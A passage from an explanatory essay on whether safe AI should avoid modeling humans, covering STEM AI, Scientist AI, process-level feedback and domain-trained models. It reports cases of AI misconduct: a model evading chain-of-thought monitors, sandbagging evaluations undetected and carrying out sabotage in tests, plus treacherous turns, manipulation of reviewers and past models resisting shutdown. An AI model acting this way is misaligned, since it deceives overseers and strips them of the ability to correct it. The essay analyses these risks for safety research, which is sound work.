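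The boundary he wants has to keep out the bad behavior but let in only enough good behavior to get humanity through the dangerous period. He accepts that it would also forbid much harmless and useful reasoning about people. In his version, the AI thinks about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers and never about humans, agents or the wider world. He hopes this division is natural enough that people could watch a system much stronger than themselves and know that it isn't misbehaving.

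Others have looked for a finer distinction. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on the problem that a camera may show a good outcome either because the outcome is good or because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC has looked for training methods that rely on tampering being "weird", meaning that it produces good readings through a different mechanism from the normal one. If researchers could separate honest persuasion from manipulation in a similar way, they would have much less reason to keep an AI ignorant of people. Garrabrant's argument depends on this being far harder than detecting whether an AI is thinking about people. That seems plausible for the warning in the appendix, where the two AIs differ only in what they do with a fact they share, but he offered an intuition rather than a proof.

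### The three-part claim

Garrabrant argues for working on such an AI because researchers may be able to build an AGI that does science and engineering without modeling humans, and this AGI may be safer than the alternatives and may be enough to save the world. He and Shah called it a STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

Garrabrant gave "moderate probability" to such systems being significantly easier to align, and a small but non-negligible probability to anyone being able to save the world with them. He gave no figures, but as an illustration, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 20% for the three parts, each assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole claim a probability of 5%. He thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention, partly because he didn't believe that any existing plan was likely to work. Shah described himself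 as slightly more pessimistic about each part.

Garrabrant did not claim to know that the STEM AI would be safer. An AI that doesn't learn to reason from people has to learn some other way, perhaps through a long automated search resembling evolution, and it may end up reasoning in alien ways that its makers don't understand. He was unsure whether this danger was worse than the difficulty of overseeing an AI that models its overseers. He wanted researchers to study both, in case one turned out to be easier to reduce.

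Kumar and Garrabrant complained in their essay that almost nobody was doing practical work on safe AI without human models. They named some research that didn't depend on them, including ways to interrupt an AI safely, measure its side effects and confine it, but they thought most concrete proposals for building a safe AGI had human modeling built in. In 2021, Garrabrant thought the idea of avoiding human models hadn't caught on mainly because he had no alternative to offer when people asked what they should do instead.

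He did sketch one plan, which he called unrealistic. Researchers would work out what they could do safely with unlimited computing power, and perhaps reliable brain scans, while a STEM AI produced plans for turning Jupiter into a computer. Once the computer was built, people would run the safe procedure on it. If they had found nothing better, they could simulate a vast hierarchy of people answering questions, in which each person can pass parts of a question to others. This would leave the engineering to the AI and the values to people. The plan illustrates how the three parts might fit together, but it leaves out how the group in charge would deal with everyone else on Earth while converting Jupiter.

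### How complete the ignorance has to be

An audit becomes less reliable by degrees as an AI learns about its reviewers, and the first things it learns do the most damage. In the made-up example, if bad designs pass 10% of the time instead of 5%, the chance that an approved design is good falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If they pass 60% of the time instead of 50%, it falls only from 0.17 to 0.14. If an AI already knows people well, then removing some of what it knows would barely improve the audit until most of it was gone.

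Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some information about people gets into almost any task, but they want researchers to decide early whether an approach will use human models at all. They write that modeling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one.

Garrabrant's later argument is stricter. A monitor can treat every thought about people as an alarm only if the AI's normal work produces almost none. A transit AI would set off the alarm all day because it has to think about passengers. The operators would then have to allow some human models and judge how the AI was using them, which Garrabrant thinks they can't do. His argument applies much better to work on transistors and scanners than to the transit system.

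The AI might also have to avoid thinking about agents of any kind, not only humans. An audience member at the 2021 conversation pointed out that an AI could attack its operators without knowing they were human, as long as it understood that they were some kind of agent. Garrabrant agreed that an AI thinking about agents in general is already scary, though less so than one thinking about humans. He was unsure whether a powerful AI could avoid thinking about agents, and said a lot of plans look doomed if every AI able to do something world-changing has to.

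The AI also has to stay ignorant after training ends. *Truth and advantage*, another forum post, describes an AI trained not to notice that the Earth is round. Unless its makers choose its later work very carefully, it will come across "some shadow of that truth", and they can't prevent this in training without damaging it so badly that it could never invent trigonometry or telescopes. An engineering AI would similarly come across plenty of evidence about its operators, for instance in the plans they sent back and the tests they asked it to repeat.

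Shah raised a related worry about stronger systems. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people would fail at a treacherous turn if it had never learned about them. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it can successfully defy its operators. But for an AI far beyond human ability, he found the STEM version much scarier. If it had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and its people, and it could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on a STEM AI forever. He agreed that this approach postpones the problem of human values, which somebody would still have to solve after the AI had done its work.

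## The case for an AI that understands people

In a comment below Arbital's entry on the behaviorist genie, Paul Christiano wrote that the idea might become relevant one day but wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He doubted that people would accept an AI that was so much less useful. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous once it thought about people, something deeper would be wrong with it. Rohin Shah later gave a general argument that the loss of usefulness would be large, and in 2021 he and Garrabrant came to agree that the restriction would also greatly reduce the operators' oversight.

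### Lost usefulness and a deeper fault

Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. An AI that knows little about people can't run a sales campaign, teach a class or negotiate a contract, and a company that built one would compete with companies whose AI could do all three. According to Arbital's copy of the comment, he thought the idea would matter only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI failed and either the world became very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group took it over.

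Shah saw the same obstacle. He thought people could probably build an AI without human models, but doubted that this would be practical for anyone with competitors. He could imagine it under strong global coordination, or if one group reached AGI far ahead of everyone else. But he doubted that such a group could carry out a pivotal act without predicting how society would react. In 2021 Garrabrant suggested that AI development would have looked more like his own proposal if nobody had thought about safety. Shah answered that people would have started training AI on human feedback anyway, because that is much easier than writing a formula for what to reward, and Garrabrant conceded the point.

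This part of the objection is a forecast about incentives, which can change. A treaty like the one MIRI has drafted would remove much of the pressure to build the most useful AI possible, but also much of the need for a pivotal act.

Christiano's other reason would apply even without competition. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He called this a "super scary bug" that would probably hurt the developers one way or another, and he assumed that MIRI would agree. Developers could keep such an AI from thinking about people, but it would still be foolish to trust it with other work.

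Kumar and Garrabrant's transit team can't tell whether its AI is trustworthy, but it still has good reason to keep the AI from modeling people. Yudkowsky doesn't treat the AI's ignorance of people as a substitute for control either, since he expects a behaviorist genie to need most of a solution to corrigibility. The dispute is over how much that ignorance adds, and Christiano thought it added little.

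### The argument from bits of information

Shah's argument is about how much a person has to tell a machine before it does what the person wants. He measured this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities, so picking out one of *N* possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. Picking out one of about a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Say a town asks an AI to plan a new water supply, and the AI can think of about a million plans. Rules that mention nobody's wishes do much of the sorting:

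| Source of information | Bits supplied | Plans left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Physics and engineering | 8 | 4,096 |
| General caution, such as keeping side effects small | 4 | 256 |
| What the people of this town want | 8 | 1 |

All 256 plans that remain after the first 12 bits deliver clean water. They differ in things such as whether the reservoir floods the old cemetery, whether crews dig up the main street during the harvest market, and which district gets its pipes first. Physics doesn't settle these choices. An AI that picks a plan at random has a 0.4% chance of choosing the one the town wants.

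Shah concluded that the most useful AI systems will be the ones that obtain the most information of this kind, interpret it correctly and act sensibly when uncertain. An AI with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, and he counted this as human modeling even if the model is only implicit in the system. An AI without such a model would therefore be limited in how useful it could be. To show the difference, he contrasted Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

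The AI also has to interpret each piece of information correctly. A preference for small side effects should favor some plans over others, but an AI that reads it as a ban will reject every plan, since any reservoir floods something. Shah similarly worried that a measure of side effects strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI that never does anything. He was more excited about methods that infer what people want from how they have left the world. If people have tended a cemetery for two centuries, for example, somebody probably wants it left alone. Such inferences give the AI more information than a general rule against side effects, and the AI treats them as evidence, not as a final answer.

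Shah also responded to Kumar and Garrabrant's list of safety research that doesn't rely on human models. He thought this research avoids human models only because it aims at safety and not usefulness, and that making the AI useful as well would require adding knowledge of people back in. He thought tools that work from a precise formal specification might be an exception, but expected them to reach a limit too.

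The water example exaggerates the problem by requiring the AI to find a single plan. If the town would be content with any of 32 plans among the 256, three more bits are enough. A task AI should therefore need fewer bits than an AI that looks for the best plan. The number also depends on the job. Designing a transistor involves far fewer questions about what people want than planning a reservoir does, so Shah's ceiling may be low for town planning and quite high for chip design.

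### Whether operators can fill in the rest

Operators know what people want, so they could supply the missing bits themselves. In the example, they only have to answer eight yes-or-no questions. The AI needs to know that the cemetery must stay dry, but not that the townspeople's grandparents are buried there.

The operators won't have a list of the eight questions that matter. A real water system involves thousands of choices, and residents wouldn't care about most of them. The AI could ask, but it has to know roughly what people care about to ask about the cemetery and skip the color of the gravel. Arbital lists the safe identification of intended goals among the unsolved problems of any task AI.

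Leaving something out of an AI's goal is more dangerous when the AI searches hard for plans. A cemetery, for example, is cheap to flood because nobody has built on it. If the operators forget to mention it, a search for the cheapest plan is likely to produce one that floods it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this goal misspecification, where a goal allows several readings and the AI pursues one that people did not intend. They compare it to law, where people who stand to gain from a loophole put a lot of effort into finding one. They think it appears impossible to state formally how right behavior differs from wrong behavior without listing every case, and that more computing power for planning can turn a small ambiguity into a serious one.

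An AI that understood the town would probably see without being told that the cemetery mattered, but it still might not protect it. Bengio and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that produces good behavior during training and different behavior afterward. An AI could flood the graves even if it knew the residents would be horrified. It could also work out which omissions the operators were unlikely to notice, which is the danger Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

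For the pivotal acts Yudkowsky has in mind, operators might manage with a long and careful specification, because they would be writing it for one enormous job and could spend months on it. But they couldn't test it at full scale first, and the job would be very different from anything they had specified before.

### Feedback on how an AI reasons

Developers can judge an AI by its results alone or also by how it reached them. If an AI designs transistors, a machine can measure how fast each one switches and how much heat it gives off. The developers can then use these measurements in training, and they contain almost no information about people.

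With process-level feedback, a person also reads the AI's reasoning and rewards or penalizes the steps. An engineer might mark down a step because it rests on an untested assumption, but also because the wording is odd, because a similar idea once failed for her, or because she is tired at the end of the week. Training pushes the AI toward reasoning that she approves of, so the AI also learns about her.

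In the 2021 conversation, Shah said that if there is no correct, human-independent way to judge reasoning, then feedback on reasoning has to contain a lot of information about the judges, and the AI will pick it up. He guessed that such feedback would give an AI doing physics ten times as much information about people, a number he said he had made up. At that rate, nine-tenths of what the AI knew about people would come from the effort to oversee it. For an AI doing sales or marketing, which already has to know a great deal about people, he guessed the feedback might add 1%.

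A team that refuses to give the AI this information can judge only its results. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described how this can be awkward even in pure engineering. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Waiting for the accelerator's results might only waste money, but the results of an act meant to change the world's situation might come too late to correct anything.

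Several well-known safety proposals depend on process-level feedback, including debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge, and Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. Shah said developers could run these proposals using feedback on results alone, but that would defeat their purpose. Debate would become a contest between two programs, much like the self-play through which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go. Both men expected that they or the proposals' supporters would be unenthusiastic about such versions.

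Garrabrant thought this problem might be avoidable if good decision-making has a core that isn't specific to humans, even if humans can't write it down as code. Judges who followed strict enough procedures might then teach the AI this core and very little about themselves. If the proposal worked as intended, he thought, well-meaning aliens could replace the human judges with almost no loss. He didn't claim that such a core exists, and he thought that in practice human judges would contribute more than the core. An audience member objected that information about people would leak through side channels even if the judges were only solving equations. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but hoped the AI might achieve something great before the leaks caused trouble.

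Shah began the conversation by claiming that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and that iterated amplification could produce a superb physics AI that didn't know much about them. By the end, he said he hadn't appreciated how much information about people process-level feedback requires. He was a little more interested in AI without human models than before, because the feedback might be adding unnecessary risks.

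He still wouldn't have put resources into it. He stood by his earlier comments on the essay. When he considered the whole plan and not only its risks, he thought iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He expected an AI trained that way to learn some things about its overseers, but expected the oversight to be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about whether people could see what an AI was doing, and they didn't resolve that disagreement.

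### Reading a model's written reasoning

Companies now rely on a kind of oversight that uses human language directly. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a monitoring program can search this text for signs that the model is cheating or planning harm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI has also said this monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behavior.

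People who oppose keeping the AI ignorant of human minds can argue that ignorance would make it harder to monitor. A model writes reasoning that people can read because it learned from text that people wrote. An engineering AI that taught itself through simulations might reason in symbols its operators can't understand, and they would lose one of their few ways to look for trouble before it happens.

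OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows how fragile the method is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehavior. OpenAI tested this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it directly encouraged the model to evade monitoring. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card called the decrease "substantial" and reported it for most output lengths.

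Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade news site Forkast. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides its real reasoning inside text that looks ordinary and unrelated, and inferred from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

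These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. The company also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. The monitors might account for part of that drop, since they may raise fewer flags when they detect less in the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it still wants to preserve this kind of monitoring, but that developers also need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

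The way developers build models can also threaten monitoring. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more of its computing without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts who spoke to the press feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

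The evidence on Astra doesn't clearly favor either side. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of human text and still became harder to read, so human language doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Garrabrant could say that a model must understand that someone is reading before it can leave out what the reader is looking for. But OpenAI told Astra about the monitoring in many of the test cases, and the tests don't show that a better understanding of people made its reasoning less readable. A looped design could also hide the reasoning of an AI that knew nothing about people.

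To read an AI's reasoning, operators also need a shared language with the AI more than they need it to understand psychology. If an AI wrote only in the English of engineering manuals, operators might easily follow its work on a pump, but its vocabulary would be inadequate for determining whether it was being honest with them.

### Human concepts and safe motives

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, asked how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that AI grown by current methods will have a tangle of strange drives and that a superintelligence with such drives would be catastrophic. By "human-like" he means motives built out of human concepts, which is different from wanting what humans want. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would be human-like in this sense if its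 concept of a paperclip were the same as people's.

Carlsmith argues that current training gives an AI concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness early. To predict human text, a model has to learn what people mean by these words, and it does so before developers start shaping its behavior. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith claims only that having the concept early makes the AI's motives more likely to end up built around it.

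Keeping an AI ignorant of people could make it harder to teach it honesty. Operators who tell an AI "don't mislead us" are using a concept about beliefs, and a behaviorist genie is supposed to have only a crude idea of what beliefs are. It might learn something that matches honesty in training but differs from it later, a substitute Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". If every misleading report in training contained at least one false sentence, an AI that learned only to avoid false sentences would look honest. It might later write a report that contained only true sentences but omitted that a reactor part had failed a test.

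Carlsmith doesn't think such a mismatch has to be disastrous. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and still agree in nearly every case that comes up. Programs that recognize cats in photographs make mistakes no human would make, but they still work well enough on pictures unlike the ones they learned from. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one that people could trust to run the universe by its own values, which would have to be almost exactly right. He suspects that small errors in an AI's concepts do less harm if it only has to reject certain actions.

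Proponents of a STEM AI can take some comfort from this, since it means an AI can be safe with motives that aren't very human. Carlsmith wants developers to control an AI's options as well as its motives, and one way he suggests is to limit its abilities. Poor knowledge of people could be one such limit. But he thinks that strange motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict in new situations, and that relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives would be extremely dangerous. Garrabrant had admitted that an AI that didn't learn to reason from people might reason in alien ways, so his design may have this problem.

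Carlsmith also pointed out that when models up to 2025 deceived people or resisted being shut down, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognize, such as finishing a task or acting on something in their instructions. He had yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly strange goal, but warned that this could change fast. These models were trained on human text, so their behavior is little evidence of how an AI trained without it would behave.

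### Knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose to keep an AI's knowledge of people and take away its goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, combines a world model that produces theories to explain what it observes with an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine returns the probability that the answer is true. It is meant to have no preference about which answer is true or what anyone does with the information.

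The Scientist AI proposal defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A program that plays chess has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label pictures as accurately as it can has none, but it would acquire one if its makers counted one label as twice as important as another. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to have a single best solution, the correct probability for each question, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effect on people.

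Such an AI would know a lot about people, including how they lie. It is trained to distinguish between somebody writing a sentence and the sentence being true. If it reads "AI will never surpass humans", it has to consider why a person might write that, and the sentence being true is only one possible reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that a scientist can study agents without taking on their aims, and that an AI could do the same.

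In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the team could ask a Scientist AI whether the reviewers would approve a design and, separately, whether the design would work. The AI could know everything about the reviewers' blind spots without exploiting them, because it would gain nothing from their approval. This would address the concern behind independent audits without keeping the AI ignorant of the reviewers, provided that training kept the two questions apart.

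One of the main jobs Bengio and colleagues propose for a Scientist AI also requires knowledge of people. The AI would act as a guardrail, estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. To do this well, it has to understand deception and predict what a dangerous AI will do. Their proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it watches, so an AI that had never learned how people get fooled would be a poor choice.

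They do accept that ignorance can help. They list narrowing an AI's knowledge to a single field as one way to make AI agents less dangerous, along with restricting its actions and limiting how far ahead it plans. They say an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence (which includes knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and goals. Removing any one of these, they argue, would eliminate most of the danger. But an AI that knew everything about matter and little about minds would lack only part of the first, so their argument doesn't establish that it would be safe.

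The Scientist AI also has dangers that an AI ignorant of people would largely avoid. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use it to write propaganda tailored to particular voters or to model how the media might help suppress an opposition. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy screen the questions and answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

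The strongest guarantees in the Scientist AI proposal hold only as computing power grows without limit. A real system would be an approximation, and the proposal describes several ways it might still develop goals. The planned first step was also more modest, a guardrail made by further training an existing model that had already learned from human text. The builders of a Scientist AI would have to show that a very knowledgeable system has no hidden goals. For a STEM AI, the builders would first have to find a way to train it, and then show that it has no hidden knowledge of people despite being very capable.

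## Whether an AI can learn engineering without learning about people

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, sketched how builders might train a STEM AI with ordinary machine learning. He judged this proposal and ten others by the same four criteria.

In this approach, the builders train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. These subjects form its sandbox, a boundary around what the AI thinks about rather than a sealed computer. The builders then use transparency tools, methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure the model isn't thinking about anything else. The training data could presumably include a textbook exercise about a loaded beam, but probably not an engineer's letter explaining why a real beam cracked, although the letter might teach the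 model more.

### Hubinger's verdict

One criterion is outer alignment, which means that people would be happy with an AI that did exactly what its training rewards. Hubinger thought a STEM AI would probably fail this criterion because, in the extreme, the best solver of engineering problems would pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as more computers and energy, and this would bring it into conflict with people. He thought the AI might still be safe overall if its builders could keep it from developing such goals in practice, and that this could be much easier if the AI had no models of humans.

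Inner alignment is the question of whether the AI that comes out of training pursues the training objective. Hubinger found a gap here that Arbital's fixed-algorithm genie also has. The AI can write a helper program that doesn't share its limits. For example, an AI that designs a chip factory might write a scheduling program that learns from the factory's records and comes to predict which supervisors ignore alarms. Hubinger wasn't sure what to do about this. The builders could try to stop any part of the model from searching for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such searches but check that each one is myopic, meaning it judges an output by a fixed standard and not by its consequences.

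He also asked whether a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. In 2020 he left this question open. Machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but nobody knew whether it would do as well on hard scientific problems as it did on language.

Hubinger had more doubts about the last criterion, whether the finished AI could do what people want from advanced AI. Protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other use of AI, and might give the AI's owners enough of an advantage to pay for making other AI safe. But many people hope that the first advanced AI will help align the second, and a STEM AI can't do that, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. Hubinger noted that none of the other ten proposals had this limitation. He also worried that a STEM AI's inventions would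 make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Its owners might reduce this danger by having it work on uploading human brains, but he found it quite unclear whether that would help.

### Games, proteins and geometry

AlphaZero learned by self-play, without human games. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant mentioned a Go program as an AI that doesn't model humans, and thought something close to self-play might also work for mathematics or simulated physics. An audience member pointed out that a computer with unlimited time could solve all such tasks by trying every possibility. No rule determines whether a brain scanner is any good in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

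AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is closer to useful science. It learned from structures that biologists had measured and from sequences found in nature, not from human prose. Shah cited it as his reason for thinking that an AI could almost certainly do some superhuman scientific work without human models. But he would have bet against anyone managing to train an AI to reason well about science in general without them.

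Mathematical systems need checking one at a time, because "language model" can mean a network trained on human prose or one that predicts symbols in a formal notation. The first AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry, used the second kind. Its network learned from 100 million synthetic examples, according to *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (2024). For the next version, DeepMind compared two models of about three billion parameters, one trained from scratch on geometry data and the other a Gemini model that had already learned from mathematical datasets. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that they performed equally well on a set of 50 olympiad problems, so prior training on other mathematics brought no clear benefit there.

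This method has limits. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that the first AlphaGeometry was closely tied to its geometric notation, so a different branch of mathematics would probably require a new round of training just as large. Adding data also brings diminishing returns. AlphaGeometry2's model solved 27 of the 50 problems after training on 200 million tokens, the small units in which such models read data, but needed more than 100 billion to reach 38. That is about four more problems for each tenfold increase in data. If the trend continued, which it may not, solving the remaining 12 would require roughly 900 times as much data.

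AlphaProof learns by trial and error in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) presents it as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. But AlphaProof is poor evidence for what an AI can learn without human writing, because it started from a pretrained language model and practiced on problems that a version of Gemini had translated from ordinary language into Lean.

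### DNA and moving fluids

Evo 2, announced in February 2025, shows that models can be trained on nonhuman data at very large scale. It has up to 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, taken from more than 128,000 genomes. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes this as the scale of the most powerful text models. The review *From rules to foundation models* describes Evo 2 as broadly able to predict and design DNA, RNA and proteins.

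*Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers used the earlier Evo models to design new genes. Bacterial genes with related functions often sit next to each other, so the researchers gave the model a stretch of DNA and had it generate a plausible continuation. The model learned biology from genomes, not textbooks, but people chose the stretch of DNA based on the function they wanted.

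Some large models are trained on physics simulations. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1.8 terabytes of them. It can simulate shock waves, heat convection and flow around solid objects without being given the equations, because it infers the rules from the example in its input. In *Walrus*, McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 19 sets of simulations ranging from astrophysics to plasma. It predicts the next snapshot of a fluid from a few earlier ones.

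One test of Walrus went well beyond its training data. When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, the two break into fingers and mix, and the mixed layer grows according to

*h* ≈ *α A g t*²

where *h* is the layer's thickness, *A* measures the difference in density, *g* is gravity and *t* is time. The number *α* has puzzled physicists for decades. Most laboratory experiments give 0.06 to 0.07, but idealized simulations give only 0.02 to 0.03. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, trained Walrus further on six flat slices of idealized simulations and then gave it the first few frames of a real experiment. Although it had never learned from laboratory data, its later predictions grew at close to the laboratory rate, with *α* near 0.07. This suggests that the way an experiment starts explains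 much of the gap.

After its general training, Walrus failed on this kind of mixing until the researchers gave it the extra simulations, and even then they didn't expect it to match the early part of the experiment. They also chose the puzzle, built the test and worked out what the answer meant. Walrus couldn't design a better fuel pump, because it takes in snapshots of fluids and produces more of them.

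A physics model may also suit Hubinger's transparency check. *Physics Steering* (2025) identified patterns inside Walrus that correspond to physical concepts, and changing these patterns altered the model's predictions in ways that people could understand. This is encouraging for learning how an AI represents matter. Showing that an AI doesn't model people is harder, and Walrus is a poor test of this because its training didn't involve people.

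### An AI that writes its own training data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) took the idea furthest by giving its system no outside data. The system starts as two small networks with random settings. One, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The computer runs the programs, and the other network, the learner, learns to predict their output one byte at a time. The generator earns rewards for programs that help the learner improve.

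The learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech, music and DNA without training on any of them. It also learned new tasks from a few examples. Given enough examples, it could reverse strings of characters almost without error, and it gradually learned to add numbers.

Cowsik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing universal structure from contingent information. Universal structure includes patterns such as copying and nesting, which appear in all kinds of data. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, such as the melting point of steel or the habits of city councils. A system can't learn these facts by running programs and has to get them from contact with the world, so Cowsik and colleagues don't see their method as a replacement for natural data. A STEM AI's builders could let it learn general patterns from its own programs,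 then supply facts about steel but not about city councils.

However, the experiment was very small. Every model had fewer than 25 million parameters, so Evo 2 is more than 1,600 times as large. The researchers also used the learner's performance on text and DNA to choose training settings, so they didn't keep natural data out of the project entirely. General patterns helped the learner predict English it had never seen, which gives some support to Shah's worry that a STEM AI could learn about people very quickly.

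### What general models learn from people

The strongest competitors of these systems are general models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains it, declared the tier saturated. No system trained without human text has come close to that across mathematics as a whole. General models do less well on more open-ended tasks. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported giving AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

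Open-ended engineering draws on skills that no domain-only system has shown. To build a brain scanner that can record every connection between neurons, for example, a team has to decide whether the lens, the dye or the cutting of the tissue is the main obstacle. It has to find out that another laboratory tried a promising dye years ago and that it faded within an hour. It also has to plan the work, with cheap tests before expensive ones and a fallback for each step that might fail. Today's general models learn these skills largely from papers, manuals, forum posts and code in which people use them.

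Choosing problems looks especially hard to learn without people. Some theorem provers practice on theorems that a partner program invents, and even these provers usually start from general language models. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) reports that the partner tends to drift toward artificially complicated theorems rather than fundamental ones. It proposes rewarding variety, which might keep the practice from getting stuck. But a system doesn't learn from that reward that brain scanners matter more than sorting gravel by color.

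The comparison doesn't prove that a STEM AI is impossible. Companies have spent far more on general models because those are what customers buy, and a restricted model with the same budget might do much better than existing ones. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges a problem that more money might not solve. People may want an AI to reproduce certain parts of human thinking because they work well, but those parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

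### The cost of starting without human examples

Shah thought this would be the main drawback. He said it seemed "really rough" to go through something like evolution to learn general reasoning when an AI could learn it from humans. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to turn simple nervous systems into ones that could do geometry, while a student can learn a good method of proof in an afternoon by watching a teacher. He expected learning from humans to be the best approach in most cases.

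Garrabrant answered that an AI trained without human examples could still have a head start, because researchers know some facts about good decision-making and can build them into the training process. He wasn't too worried that this would leak information about people, because the AI would be getting a principle rather than a record of how anyone behaves. He also doubted that the way humans actually make decisions is much more useful than their ideas about how decisions should be made. Shah agreed that building in such facts would help. He thought that each additional piece of good decision-making people specify should speed up the search, and that learning from human experts is the extreme case, in which the AI gets a great many pieces at once. He still disagreed with Garrabrant about how much there is to learn from humans, though he wasn't confident about it.

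The self-play experiment shows how much one such piece can help. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but realized that a program could earn that reward by adding random noise. After trying several alternatives, they settled on a rule that favors programs that push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Human researchers devised this rule, but it contains essentially no information about them. With it, the generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...) by round 512. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average, so the rule made the search for that sequence over 100 times as fast.

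This gives Garrabrant modest support. Finding short programs that make number sequences is much simpler than inventing a scanner, and nobody knows how many more rules of this kind an AI would need or whether people could write them all down. The hardest to write may be rules for judgment, such as when to give up on a promising idea. Engineers learn this partly by watching other engineers, and often can't explain it.

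### The people inside technical data

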